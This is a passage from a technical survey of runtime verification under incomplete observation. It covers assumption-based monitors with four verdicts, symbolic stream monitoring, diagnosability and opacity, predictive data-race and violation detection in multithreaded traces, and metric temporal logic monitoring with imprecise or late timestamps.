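The gap calculation can account for some types of event being lost more often than others if the analyst knows the probability λ(v) that the record loses event v. For a gap of one event, the algorithm multiplies each b(j, v) by λ(v), and for a recorded event it multiplies by 1 − λ(v). Suppose the rover's record loses half of all failures but only 5% of other events. After "command, dispatch, gap", the weights are 0.902 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 for a success, 0.028 × 0.5 ≈ 0.014 for a failure and 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0035 for neither. Dividing the failure weight by the sum of all three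 gives a failure probability of about 22%, eight times the earlier 2.8%.

To estimate λ(v), the analyst needs a second, complete record of at least some runs, for example from a test system that logs everything. If these records give only a range for λ(v), the monitor can report the highest risk within that range, as with interval models. If λ for failures is between 5% and 50%, the probability of a failure in the rover's gap is between 2.8% and 22%.

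## Using assumptions about the system to infer what was not observed

Engineers often know things about a system that its traces don't record, such as how a machine reacts to commands. Hidden Markov models express this knowledge as probabilities. A simpler model only separates the runs that can occur from those that cannot. A monitor can use it to rule out impossible ways of filling the gaps in a trace. If all the remaining ways give the same result for a property, the monitor can give a definite verdict, even when the property depends on variables it never observes.

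### A valve without a position sensor

Suppose a valve can send water left, send it right or be shut. No sensor reports its position, but the monitor receives the commands "left" and "right" and the readings of a flow meter in the pipe that leads to the valve. An engineer supplies three rules:

- On each command, the valve either turns at once to the commanded side or jams shut.
- It then stays in that position until the next command.
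- The meter shows flow exactly when the valve is not shut.

The last command and the current flow reading therefore determine the valve's position. If water is flowing, the valve points to the side last commanded, and otherwise it is shut.

The requirement ¬shut U right means that the valve must send water right at some point and must not shut before then. Suppose the commands are "left" and then "right", and the meter shows flow at both steps. Without the rules, the valve could have been in any of three positions at each step, so there are nine completions and the verdict is "unknown". The rules leave only "left, right", which satisfies the requirement.

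| Commands | Flow | Possible positions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | yes, yes | left, right | true |
| left, right | yes, no | left, shut | false |
| left, right, no new command | yes, no, yes | none | out-of-model |

The last record contradicts the rules, because a jammed valve cannot reopen without a command.

### Four verdicts

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (2019), define verdicts of this kind for any LTL requirement φ. The user supplies a model K, which may be a detailed description of the system or a single constraint, such as "p occurs at most once". The completions are the infinite traces that K allows and that fit every observation so far. If there are none, the verdict is "out-of-model". Otherwise, as before, the verdict is true if φ holds on every completion, false if it holds on none,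 and unknown if it holds on only some. Here, however, the user can choose the position in the trace at which φ must hold.

Each observation is a logical formula about the observable variables. The formula "p" leaves q unknown, while "p or q, but not both" relates their values without fixing either. Like the marker χ, the formula "true" means only that a step has passed. The monitor can therefore observe different variables at different steps.

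A model can also rule out future events. For G (p → F s), which means that s eventually follows every p, an ordinary monitor never reaches a definite verdict. But if the model allows s to become true at most twice, and s has already become true twice and is now false, any later p violates the requirement.

Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* that writing the assumption into a single monitored formula fails because the monitor can never confirm that the assumption holds. The formula "if the rules always hold, then ¬shut U right" can become true but never false, since a later breach of the rules would make it true. The formula "the rules always hold, and ¬shut U right" can never become true, since the same breach would make it false. Monitoring both formulas together recovers all four verdicts, but only if LTL can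 express the assumption and the monitor treats hidden variables precisely.

### Two belief states

The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues maintains two belief states, one for runs that satisfy the requirement and one for runs that violate it:

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into automata, and combine each with the model. A combined state consists of a state of the model and some true-or-false values about the rest of the run, for instance whether ¬shut U right holds from the next step on.
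2. Put the initial states in which φ holds into one set and those in which it fails into the other. Remove any state that has no permitted infinite continuation.
3. For each observation, replace every state with its possible successors, and remove those that contradict the observation or have no permitted infinite continuation.
4. If both sets are empty, report "out-of-model". If only the set for φ is empty, report "false", and if only the set for ¬φ is empty, report "true". Otherwise, report "unknown".

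After "left" with flow, both sets contain the position "left", but they differ in whether ¬shut U right holds from the next step on. After "right" with flow, the valve must be in position "right", where the formula holds. No state in the set for ¬φ has a successor that fits this observation, so this set becomes empty and the verdict is "true".

The sets can be very large, so the program represents them as binary decision diagrams, a compact form of logical formula. The time to process each observation depends on the model and the requirement but not on the length of the trace.

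### Starting again without losing the history

As long as the system follows the model, a definite verdict never changes, so the monitor has nothing more to report about that requirement. Restarting the monitor would discard what it has inferred from the record about the system's state. Cimatti and colleagues therefore add a reset that moves the requirement's starting point to the current step but keeps this information. The algorithm merges the two belief states into the set of all system states that fit the record, advances this set by one step, and splits it again according to whether φ holds from the new position.

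Suppose the requirement is that p never occurs, and the assumption is that p occurs at most once. When p occurs, the verdict is "false". After a reset, the verdict is "true", because the assumption rules out another p. If p does occur again, the verdict is "out-of-model". A monitor restarted from scratch would instead report "unknown" after the first p and "false" after the second.

### Experiments with NuRV

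Cimatti and colleagues implemented the method in NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv. They tested it on 55 common LTL patterns under the assumption that s becomes true at most twice. The assumption made eight non-monitorable patterns monitorable. It also led to earlier verdicts on some traces for 15 patterns, but only five of these patterns had earlier verdicts on more than 50 of 500 random traces.

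A more realistic test used a model of an assembly line that fills bottles with two ingredients. Every bottle at the last position must contain both, but a hidden fault can make a filling step fail. In one trace, the fault occurred at state 4. The monitor with the model reported the violation at state 6, because a bottle that misses an ingredient never receives it later. The monitor without the model reported it only at state 10, when the bottle had reached the last position. The researchers used the model checker to find a trace on which the two monitors differed, so the example shows that early warnings are possible but not how common they are.

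Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) report that NuRV generated monitors for all 55 patterns in 0.467 seconds, while an existing tool, RV-Monitor, took 78.6 seconds to generate 37. On a trace of ten million states, each NuRV monitor took about 250 milliseconds, and the RV-Monitor versions took from 500 milliseconds to more than six seconds. All variables were observable in this comparison, and the only assumption was that no two were true at once, so the figures do not show how long it takes to generate a monitor with a large model and hidden variables.

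Later work covers more kinds of system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, use model checking to obtain verdicts for systems with infinitely many states. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) represents assumptions as timed automata, which have clocks, and allows for uncertainty in both the data and timing of events.

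### Observations as constraints for a solver

Assumptions about numbers require a different method, such as constraint solving. Lola is a stream-monitoring language in which equations define each output from current and earlier values. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez treat these equations as constraints, with a separate variable for each stream at each step. An exact reading fixes its variable, an imprecise one limits it to a range, and a missing one leaves it free. Assumptions are additional constraints. To check whether an output must be true, a solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and make the output false. If there are none, the output must be true.

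Suppose a monitor adds up the last three readings of a processor's load and checks that the sum is at most 15. It updates the sum by adding the newest reading and subtracting the one from three steps earlier:

sumₜ = sumₜ₋₁ + loadₜ − loadₜ₋₃

The first reading, x, is missing, but by assumption every load is between 1 and 10. The next readings are 4, 5 and 3. The sum of the first three readings is x + 9, which is between 10 and 19, so the verdict is unknown. To get the sum of the latest three readings at the next step, the monitor adds 3 and subtracts x. A method that stores only ranges calculates that this sum is between 10 + 3 − 10 = 3 and 19 + 3 − 1 = 21. It can never calculate the exact sum again, because it does not record that the old sum includes the same x that it subtracts. With symbolic constraints, the sum is x + 9 + 3 − x = 12, and the monitor can confirm that it is within the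 limit.

The number of constraints grows with every step, so a long run would eventually exhaust the monitor's memory. But future equations refer to only a few recent values, so the monitor can replace all the old constraints with a shorter description of how those values depend on one another. In the example, x no longer matters after the fourth step.

Whether this compression loses information depends on the kind of data:

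- **Booleans.** A fixed number of true-or-false values has a fixed number of combinations. The monitor only needs to store which ones are still possible, so compression is exact and memory stays constant.
- **Linear algebra.** If linear equations connect the values, the monitor can rewrite the recent ones in terms of a limited number of unknowns. This is also exact with constant memory.
- **Both together.** Compression is sound but not always exact. A comparison such as "the sum is at most 15" cuts off part of the region of possible values. After many such cuts, a description of fixed size may have to cover a larger region. The monitor can then miss a definite verdict but cannot issue a wrong one.

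*Symbolic runtime verification for monitoring under uncertainties and assumptions* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues, 2026) includes formal proofs of correctness and case studies on car emissions tests and heart monitoring.

### How soon an event can or must happen

Sometimes an operator needs to know how much time is left before a violation. Kallwies and colleagues address this with recurrent monitoring, which evaluates the requirement again at each position. Their monitor outputs two numbers, (n, m), meaning that an event such as a robot's crash cannot happen in fewer than n steps and must happen within m. If the output is (3, ∞), no crash is possible for the next two steps, so the robot may be able to accelerate. If it is (2, 5), a crash is inevitable, and an emergency stop may be the only countermeasure left.

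A search through the monitor's states calculates both numbers. For a state in which the event has not yet happened, n is one more than the smallest n among its successors, and m is one more than the largest m. A loop that avoids the event makes m infinite. The search as printed can overwrite a correct result with (∞, ∞), which would rule out a crash that could be two steps away. Calculating n with a standard shortest-path algorithm avoids this error.

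When readings are missing, the monitor takes the smallest n and the largest m over all possible states. Assumptions rule out some of these states. In one example, the assumption is that q holds at the step after every p. The monitor does not receive the value of p at step 1, but q is false at step 2, so p must have been false at step 1. This narrows the output at step 2 from (0, ∞) to (0, 0), which means the event is happening now. The output at step 3 also narrows, from (0, ∞) to (0, 1), even though nothing is observed at that step.

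Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues extend such predictions to data streams in *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*. No algorithm can make perfect predictions for all data streams, so their method approximates the predictions.

### When an assumption is wrong

A wrong assumption can produce wrong verdicts that look certain. Suppose the real valve can stick, so that it keeps sending water to the old side after a new command. If the commands are "left" and then "right", with flow at both steps, a valve stuck on the left sends water left both times. The monitor reports "true" although no water has gone right. Without the three rules, it would have reported "unknown".

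The out-of-model verdict does not protect against this error, because it appears only when the record is impossible under the model, and a working valve could have produced this one. The verdict can also arrive too late. In the last record of the valve table, the monitor reports "false" at the second step and "out-of-model" at the third, when an operator may already have acted. NuRV can also generate simpler monitors that stop at the first definite verdict and so never issue the correction. The out-of-model verdict also does not identify the faulty assumption. The valve may have reopened by itself, or the meter may have failed for one step.

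A weaker assumption is safer because, if a model K′ allows every trace that K allows, replacing K with K′ can change a definite verdict to "unknown" but never "true" to "false" or the reverse. If the model allows the valve to stick, flow after the command "right" is consistent with two positions, so the verdict is "unknown". No flow still proves that the valve is shut, so that verdict remains "false". But the monitor can no longer confirm success when the valve works properly.

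An engineer can run two monitors side by side, one with the strong assumption and one with the weak assumption. If both give the same definite verdict, that verdict does not depend on what the strong assumption adds. If only the monitor with the strong assumption gives a definite verdict, the engineer should report that assumption with the verdict.

### Whether a hidden fault must come to light

An engineer can determine before the system runs whether the observations would reveal a particular fault, including a breach of an assumption. The engineer first needs a model that allows the fault. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay D if it satisfies

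G (e → Xᴰ K P e),

where e is the hidden fault, Xᴰ means "D steps later", P means "now or at some earlier step", and K means "the observer knows". The observer knows something if it is true in every trace of the system that fits the observations.

For example, suppose a system outputs p at every step until a hidden error occurs. If it then outputs one more p, followed by r forever, the observer detects the error two steps after it happens. If any finite number of p's can come before the first r, the observer always detects the error eventually, but no delay D is long enough for every run. If the system keeps outputting p forever, the observer never detects the error.

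To check a delay of D steps, a program can search for two runs with the same observations, one with a fault and the other still free of faults D steps after it. The system is diagnosable with that delay exactly when no such pair exists, and the check takes polynomial time. If the system is diagnosable, a single observer can also use the absence of an alarm to confirm that no fault had occurred up to D steps ago.

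Opacity guarantees the opposite, that the observer can never be sure a secret event has happened. This is useful when, for instance, a log should show general activity but not reveal that someone opened a confidential file. But if the secret event is a violation, no sound monitor can ever report it. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably much harder than checking diagnosability. The program must compare each record with the whole set of runs that could have produced it, because searching through pairs of runs is not enough.

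When the record contains only the commands and the flow meter readings, a valve stuck on the wrong side is opaque, because a working valve can always produce the same record. Suppose the engineer adds a level sensor that shows a rise in the right-hand tank after three steps of inflow. If every command lasts at least three steps, the sensor reveals any such fault. If some commands last only one or two steps, the sensor reveals the fault in some runs but not others, so the fault is neither diagnosable nor opaque.

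## Predicting violations from the partial order of concurrent events

A multithreaded program can produce its events in a different order on each run, even with the same input, because the operating system decides when each thread runs. Even a complete and exact trace of one run may therefore show only one of several possible orders. Predictive analysis uses that trace to find violations that could occur in other runs.

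### The happened-before order

Some pairs of events had to occur in the recorded order, while others could have gone either way. Leslie Lamport's happened-before order, from 1978, separates the two. For processes that communicate only by messages, event e happened before event f if

- e comes before f in the same process,
- e is the sending and f the receipt of the same message, or
- a chain of such steps leads from e to f.

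Chen and Roşu (2007), in *Parametric and Sliced Causality*, also describe a version for threads that share memory. If two threads access the same variable and at least one of them writes to it, the partial order places the earlier access before the later one. Two reads can be swapped without consequence, but swapping a read with a later write might change the value read and make the program take a different path. Starting a thread counts as a message to it, and releasing a lock counts as a message to the thread that acquires it next.

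Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. A linearization is a total order of all the events that respects the happened-before order. Two threads with ten events each and no communication have 184,756 linearizations.

A consistent cut is a set of events that includes every cause of each member. It describes a point that the program could have reached. If thread A produces a1 and a2, thread B produces b1 and b2, and they do not communicate, there are nine consistent cuts:

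```
                   { }
                 /     \
             a1           b1
          /      \     /      \
    a1 a2         a1 b1         b1 b2
          \      /     \      /
         a1 a2 b1      a1 b1 b2
                 \     /
               a1 a2 b1 b2
```

Each line adds one event, so every path from top to bottom is a linearization. There are six such paths here. Communication removes cuts; for example, if a1 must come before b1, the cuts {b1} and {b1, b2} disappear, leaving seven cuts and three paths.

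### A correct run that reveals a violation

Suppose that no thread may read a file after any thread has closed it. Thread A opens the file (a1), starts thread B and then reads the file (a2). Thread B writes a log entry (b1) and closes the file (b2). The recorded order is the first of three possible ones:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| open, read, log, close | correct |
| open, log, read, close | correct |
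| open, log, close, read | violation |

A monitor can find the violation without listing the linearizations. For each cut, it stores the set of automaton states reachable by some path to that cut, much as a monitor tracks the possible states after a gap. Let the automaton be in s0 before the file is closed, in s1 afterwards and in s2 after a violation. The cut {open, read, log} has the set {s0}, and the cut {open, log, close} has {s1}. Adding close to the first gives s1, and adding read to the second gives s2. The full set of events therefore has {s1, s2}, so a violation is possible.

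A program can determine which events are concurrent by attaching a vector clock to each one. The clock lists how many events in each thread happened before this event, counting the event itself. In the example, the clocks are [1, 0] for open, [2, 0] for read, [1, 1] for log and [1, 2] for close. One event happened before another exactly when no number in its clock is larger than the corresponding number in the other's. Read and close are concurrent because each has a number larger than the other's. *Online efficient predictive safety analysis of multithreaded programs* (Sen, Rosu and Agha, 2006) uses such clocks to predict violations from successful runs.

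The recorded run satisfied the requirement, so the predicted violation is a finding about the program. If the record did not show whether the read or the close came first, the three linearizations would be possible completions of the record, and the verdict on the run would be "unknown".

A reordering is feasible if every program that can produce the recorded trace can also produce the reordered one. Predictive analysis reports a violation if some feasible reordering violates the requirement. A common definition, which Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan (2020) use in *The Complexity of Dynamic Data Race Prediction*, accepts a reordering if

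1. each thread performs its recorded events in their recorded order, though it may stop early,
2. no two threads hold the same lock at once, and
3. every read gets its value from the same write as in the recorded trace.

A trace has a predictable data race if such a reordering leads to a point where two threads are both about to access the same variable and at least one of them is about to write to it. A predictive monitor is sound if every violation it reports can occur. The program may still be incorrect when a sound monitor reports nothing, since other inputs might lead to code that the recorded run never reached.

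### Removing unnecessary constraints

The happened-before order often contains more constraints than the program imposes. Suppose both threads in the file example acquire the same lock, A for the read and B for the close. In the recorded run, A releases the lock before B acquires it, so the read happened before the close and the monitor finds no violation. But the lock only keeps the two operations from overlapping, so B could have acquired it first and closed the file before A read it.

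*Sound Predictive Race Detection in Polynomial Time* (Smaragdakis, Evans and colleagues, 2012) introduced a weaker order called causally-precedes, which can drop the recorded order between two sections under the same lock if they contain no conflicting accesses.

The sliced causality of Chen and Roşu uses the program's code to remove ordering constraints that do not affect the requirement. In their example, the main thread authenticates a resource and sets a flag. A second thread checks the flag, waits if it is not set, then accesses the resource. The check uses "if" instead of "while", so the second thread does not recheck the flag after waking and may access the resource before the main thread authenticates it. In the recorded run, authentication came first. The happened-before order hides the error because it links authentication to the access through the flag.

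Their method works as follows:

1. Select the events that matter to the requirement, here the authentication and the access.
2. Add every event on which these depend, directly or indirectly. An event depends on a choice that determines whether it occurs, and a read depends on the write that supplied its value.
3. Add choices that could have produced further relevant events.
4. Order the selected events only by these dependencies and by the order within each thread.

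The access occurs whether or not the "if" condition holds, so it does not depend on the flag. The method therefore finds the order in which the access comes first. With "while", the thread reaches the access only once the flag is set, so the access depends on the flag and the method reports no violation. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the code analysis finds every such dependency.

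On nine Java programs, sliced causality reduced the number of direct dependencies between threads from 365 to 48, although one program accounted for 238 of the 317 removed. It found ten data races and raised no false alarms, while the happened-before order found three races on the same traces. Chen and Roşu do not report running times.

In *Effective Predictive Runtime Analysis Using Sliced Causality and Atomicity*, Chen, Şerbănuţă and Roşu relax the order further by treating a write and the reads that receive its value as a block. Another write to the same variable may come before or after the block but not inside it. Sections under the same lock follow the same rule, so they can swap order, as the file example requires.

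### The maximal causal model

How far an analysis can relax the order without raising false alarms depends on what the trace records. Suppose one thread sets x to 1 and then sets a synchronization variable y to 1, while another thread reads y and then x. In one version of the program, the second thread reads y once. In another, it repeats the read until y is no longer 0. Both versions can produce the same reads and writes. The accesses to x are a data race in the first version, because the second thread reads x whatever the value of y, but not in the second version, because the loop can end only after the write to x.

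In *Maximal Sound Predictive Race Detection with Control Flow Abstraction*, Huang, Meredith and Rosu (2014) record a branch event whenever a thread makes a choice that may affect what it does next. A reordering may change the values a thread reads, but the thread can pass a branch only if all its earlier reads returned their recorded values.

The resulting maximal causal model contains every trace that can be produced by all programs able to produce the recorded trace. For any trace outside the model, Huang and colleagues construct a program that can produce the recorded trace but not the other one. So no sound detector with the same input can find a race that the model misses. The proof assumes that all memory operations take effect in one global order that respects the order within each thread.

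Their tool, RV-Predict, searches the model with an SMT solver, a type of constraint solver. In one example, thread 1 starts thread 2 (event 1), acquires a lock (2), writes x (3), writes y (4) and releases the lock (5). Thread 2 begins (6), acquires the lock (7), reads y (8), releases the lock (9) and reads x (10). Let Oₑ be the position of event e in the reordering. Events 3 and 10 race if the solver can satisfy these constraints:

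- Order within threads: O₁ < O₂ < … < O₅ and O₆ < O₇ < … < O₁₀
- Thread start: O₁ < O₆
- Lock: O₅ < O₇ or O₉ < O₂
- Race: O₁₀ − O₃ = 1

The solver finds the order 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2, 3, 10, in which thread 2 acquires the lock first. The read of y then returns 0 instead of 1, but no branch comes between that read and the read of x. Both happened-before and causally-precedes miss this race because both locked sections access y.

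Huang and colleagues compared four methods on one trace from each of seven large Java systems. The table gives the races found and the analysis time. The earlier solver method, by Said and others, requires every read in the trace to return its recorded value.

| Program | Events | Happened-before | Causally-precedes | Earlier solver method | RV-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP server | 59,000 | 27 (1.3 s) | 31 (1.6 s) | 3 (96 s) | 37 (34 s) |
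| Jigsaw | 4.6 million | 7 (5.9 s) | 7 (6.2 s) | 14 (92 s) | 15 (81 s) |
| Derby | 856,000 | 12 (23 s) | 14 (24 s) | 15 (over 1 h) | 118 (1,820 s) |
| Sunflow | 14.8 million | 2 (14.9 s) | 2 (14.4 s) | 2 (14.5 s) | 2 (14.6 s) |
| Xalan | 12.5 million | 3 (12.5 s) | 5 (13.5 s) | 107 (14.6 s) | 108 (14.6 s) |
| Lusearch | 11.3 million | 15 (11.9 s) | 15 (12.3 s) | 15 (12.8 s) | 16 (12.1 s) |
| Eclipse | 14.3 million | 2 (14.5 s) | 2 (37.2 s) | 2 (23.6 s) | 3 (17.3 s) |
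| Total | | 68 | 76 | 158 | 299 |

RV-Predict found 231 more races than detection based on the happened-before order, but 211 of these were in Derby and Xalan. On Derby it took about 80 times as long. All four methods analyzed the traces in windows of 10,000 events, so they missed any race between events in different windows. RV-Predict also stopped analyzing a pair of accesses after one minute. Its results are therefore maximal only within a window and only if the solver finishes within that limit.

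*Tolerate Control Flow Changes for Sound Data Race Prediction* presents ToccRace, a tool that can infer that a race exists even if reordering the trace's events might change which branches the program takes. Its tests included 427 traces of the database system MySQL, 3.4 terabytes in total.

### The complexity of race prediction

Mathur and colleagues study whether two given accesses in a trace of n events from k threads form a predictable race. They use the three conditions above, under which every read must still read from its original write. RV-Predict allows more reorderings, so their results do not carry over to it directly.

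| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Any number of threads | NP-hard |
| Fixed number of threads | at most proportional to k · n²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ |
| Number of threads as a parameter | W[1]-hard |
| Communication between threads forms a tree | at most proportional to k² · d · n² · log n, for d variables and locks |
| Two threads | no n²⁻ᵋ algorithm for any ε > 0, if the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds |
| Few changes of order allowed | proportional to n, if certain other properties of the trace are bounded |

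Communication forms a tree when, for example, each client shares data only with a central server. The algorithm in the last row considers only reorderings that reverse at most a fixed number of pairs of conflicting writes or lock acquisitions.

The negative results rest on different assumptions. NP-hardness rules out an efficient general algorithm unless P = NP. W[1]-hardness rules out an algorithm that runs in time f(k) · nᶜ, with the same exponent c for every k, unless FPT = W[1]. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture concerns finding two binary vectors, one from each of two sets of n vectors, that have no 1 in the same position. Under the conjecture, no algorithm can do this much faster than by comparing all pairs.

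The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture follows from the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to test whether a logical formula can be true. The converse is not known, so the conjecture could hold even if the hypothesis is false. The bound for two threads depends only on the conjecture, and the NP-hardness result does not depend on either.

Research on more efficient or more powerful race prediction continues with *Enhanced Data Race Prediction Through Modular Reasoning* (2025) and *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (2026).

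### Patterns that allow fast prediction

For requirements other than the absence of races, a monitor can use the cuts as in the file example. This method works for any regular language, meaning any set of traces that a finite automaton can recognize. But the number of cuts can grow as nᵅ, where n is the number of events and α is usually the number of threads. A million events divided equally among three threads can have up to about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ cuts.

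Ang and Mathur (2023), in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for every regular language if a k-set version of the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds. Their proof reduces the k-set problem to predictive monitoring, so a substantially faster monitor would give a faster algorithm for that problem. The theorem assumes the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the proof uses it only to obtain this conjecture.

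One of their limits holds without any unproved assumption. Suppose a, b and c are all independent. Then a trace can be reordered into the form abcabc…abc exactly when the three events occur equally often. A monitor with fixed memory cannot keep these counts when traces can be arbitrarily long.

Ang and Mathur reduce the time and memory needed by restricting the requirement to pattern languages and finite unions of them. A pattern language contains every trace in which certain events a₁, …, a_d occur in that order, with anything before, between and after them. In the file example, the violation is the pattern "close, read". Their algorithm runs in time proportional to the length of the trace and uses a fixed amount of memory. It considers only reorderings that swap neighbouring independent events, so it misses the violation if both operations use the same lock.

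For each event that might belong to the pattern, the algorithm keeps an "after set" of the types of event that must follow it. In the file example, the after set of the read starts as {read}. The log entry and the close depend on nothing in this set, so neither joins it. The close can therefore move ahead of the read, and the algorithm reports a possible violation. If A sends a signal after reading and B waits for it before closing the file, the algorithm reports no violation. The signal joins the set because it comes from the same thread as the read, the wait because it depends on the signal, and the close because it follows the wait.

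Ang and Mathur prove two facts that let the algorithm check longer patterns without searching every combination of events. If each pair of events in the wrong order can be swapped on its own, all such pairs can be swapped together. For each partial match, the algorithm needs to keep only the latest suitable events. A pattern of four events has at most 64 kinds of partial match.

The printed pseudocode stores too few partial matches. It stores only rearrangements of the beginning of the pattern, so for "close, read" it never stores a read on its own and misses the violation in the example. It needs to store partial matches from any part of the pattern, which the lemmas behind it already cover.

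Patterns cannot express the absence of an event. For example, "a transfer with no earlier approval" is not a pattern, because adding an approval at the start of a trace removes this violation but never stops the trace from matching a pattern. If the trace contains exactly one approval, the pattern "transfer, approval" finds the same violations. These reorderings keep all the events, so an approval that does not come before the transfer must come after it.

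### When synchronization events are missing

Predictive analysis is sound only if the trace contains all the synchronization between threads. Suppose thread A reads a file and then signals thread B, which waits for the signal before closing the file. If the trace omits the signal and the wait, the read and the close appear concurrent, and the monitor predicts a violation that cannot happen. If the trace omits the read instead, the monitor misses any violation that involves it.

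When the gaps are marked, a monitor can avoid false alarms by rejecting any reordering that moves an event across a gap, but it then misses every violation that depends on such a move. *Precise and Maximal Race Detection from Incomplete Traces* (2016) presents a less restrictive approach for traces that lack the events inside some methods, for instance because nobody instrumented a library. Its tool, RDIT, records each call to such a method and uses the memory addresses available to the method to determine whether the call might have synchronized threads. RDIT allows reorderings across calls that could not have synchronized threads, and still raises no false alarms.

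## Imprecise timestamps, clock skew and late events

Most of the methods described so far depend only on the order of events. Many requirements also set time limits. To check these, a monitor needs timestamps, which may be wrong or arrive late.

### Requirements with time limits

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, extends LTL by attaching time intervals to its operators. F[a, b] φ means that φ holds at some point between a and b seconds from now, and G[a, b] φ means that it holds throughout that period. "Every request is answered within 5 seconds" becomes

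G (request → F[0, 5] answer)

MTL's pointwise semantics evaluates formulas only at recorded events, while its continuous semantics evaluates them at every moment. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) uses the continuous semantics for machine data from Siemens, where a sensor records a new reading only when it exceeds the last one by a fixed margin, and other events can happen between readings.

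### How a small error leaves the verdict open

Suppose each timestamp may be wrong by up to 1 second in either direction, and the log shows a request at second 10 and its answer at second 14.5. The logged delay is 4.5 seconds, but the real delay could be anything from 2.5 seconds (request at 11, answer at 13.5) to 6.5 seconds (request at 9, answer at 15.5). A violation of a time limit may therefore go undetected.

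If δ is the greatest possible error of one timestamp, the real delay differs from the measured one by at most 2δ. With a limit of 5 seconds and δ = 1, this gives three cases:

| Measured delay | Verdict |
|---|---|
| up to 3 seconds | true |
| more than 3 and up to 7 seconds | unknown |
| more than 7 seconds | false |

An ordinary monitor can produce these verdicts if the engineer adjusts the limit. Tightening it to 5 − 2δ = 3 seconds makes a "true" verdict reliable, and relaxing it to 5 + 2δ = 7 seconds makes a "false" verdict reliable. Running both monitors gives all three verdicts. For a minimum waiting time, the adjustments are reversed. If two login attempts must be at least 5 seconds apart, a measured interval of 7 seconds or more proves compliance, and one of less than 3 seconds proves a violation.

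These margins are wider than necessary if both timestamps come from one clock with a constant error, because the error cancels out.

Timestamp errors can also change the apparent order of events, which affects even requirements with no time limit. In an example from Taleb and colleagues, the log shows p and q at second 1 and r at second 2, each with an error of up to 1 second. The real order may have been q at 0.6, r at 1.2 and p at 1.3 seconds.

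### When an ordinary monitor is still right

Adjusting limits by hand is easy for a single deadline but not for a formula with several nested operators. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014), in *On Real-Time Monitoring*, identify classes of MTL formulas for which a monitor designed for exact timestamps can still reach correct conclusions. As Taleb and colleagues describe the method, the monitor takes the timestamps at face value but checks a relaxed formula. This formula replaces every atomic statement p with

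tf(p) = (p held at some point in the last δ seconds) ∨ F[0, δ] p

If tf(p) is false at some moment, p cannot have held at that moment in any trace that fits the timestamps. If tf(p) is true, p may have held at that moment, or only slightly earlier or later.

For this reason, a formula qualifies if every atomic statement in it is negated once all negations have been moved inward as far as possible. When the observed trace satisfies the relaxed version of such a formula, every trace that fits the timestamps satisfies the original. An example is the rule that no restart may occur within 5 seconds after an alarm:

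G (¬alarm ∨ G[0, 5] ¬restart)

With δ = 1, the relaxed version holds if no restart has a timestamp between 2 seconds before an alarm and 7 seconds after it, and the rule then certainly holds too. If the relaxed version fails, the verdict is "unknown", because the restart may actually have happened outside the forbidden period.

The rule about requests does not qualify, because it is equivalent to G (¬request ∨ F[0, 5] answer), in which "answer" is not negated. Relaxing "request" makes the rule stricter, since the deadline must be met even if the request came a second early. Relaxing "answer" makes the rule more lenient by the same amount. The two effects cancel out, so the relaxed formula accepts any measured delay of up to 5 seconds, including the delay of 4.5 seconds, even though the true delay may violate the rule.

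By the same reasoning, a "false" verdict can be trusted for formulas without negated statements. For example, if the relaxed version of "an answer arrives within the first 5 seconds" is false, no answer can have arrived in that period.

### Late messages with correct timestamps

If a message has an exact timestamp but arrives late, any uncertainty this causes in the monitor's verdict lasts only until the message arrives. A simple solution is to store messages and sort them by timestamp before monitoring, but this can delay the report of a violation that the messages received so far already prove. Basin and colleagues' 2019 algorithm instead processes messages as they arrive, in any order.

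The algorithm divides the timeline into exact points and gaps. It starts with one gap from zero to infinity. A message with timestamp τ splits the gap around τ into an earlier gap, the point τ and a later gap. If the system numbers its events, the monitor can remove a gap once it has received events with consecutive numbers, one on each side of the gap.

For each point and gap, the monitor stores whether each part of the formula is true, false or unknown. These values form a graph, with edges from each part to the larger parts that depend on it. When a message settles an unknown value, the monitor updates the values that depend on it and discards whatever is no longer needed. Once the whole formula is known to be true or false at some point, the monitor reports that value.

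Suppose a request arrives at second 10, and events 2 and 3 reach the monitor in the wrong order:

| Message | Gaps after second 10 | Was the request answered in time? |
|---|---|---|
| event 1: request at 10 | from 10 onwards | unknown |
| event 3: log entry at 17 | between 10 and 17; from 17 onwards | unknown |
| event 2: answer at 13 | from 17 onwards | true |

If event 2 had instead been a log entry at second 16, the monitor would have reported "false", since no event could then have occurred between seconds 10 and 16.

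The monitor never retracts a definite verdict when a late message arrives, but this guarantee depends on correct timestamps. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that if the clocks are inaccurate, the verdicts may hold only for the timestamps the monitor received.

Like other piecewise methods, the algorithm misses some verdicts that the record would support. No algorithm can avoid this for all of MTL. A precise monitor would report "false" at the start for exactly the formulas that no trace can satisfy, such as G (p ∧ F ¬p), and recognizing these formulas is undecidable.

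### Throughput and the effect of delay

Basin and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial bank logs that each covered 60 seconds. They delayed every message by a random amount. Variation in the delay changes the order of messages, so they raised the delay's standard deviation from 0 to 10 time units. The average delay does not matter in such a test because it shifts all messages equally.

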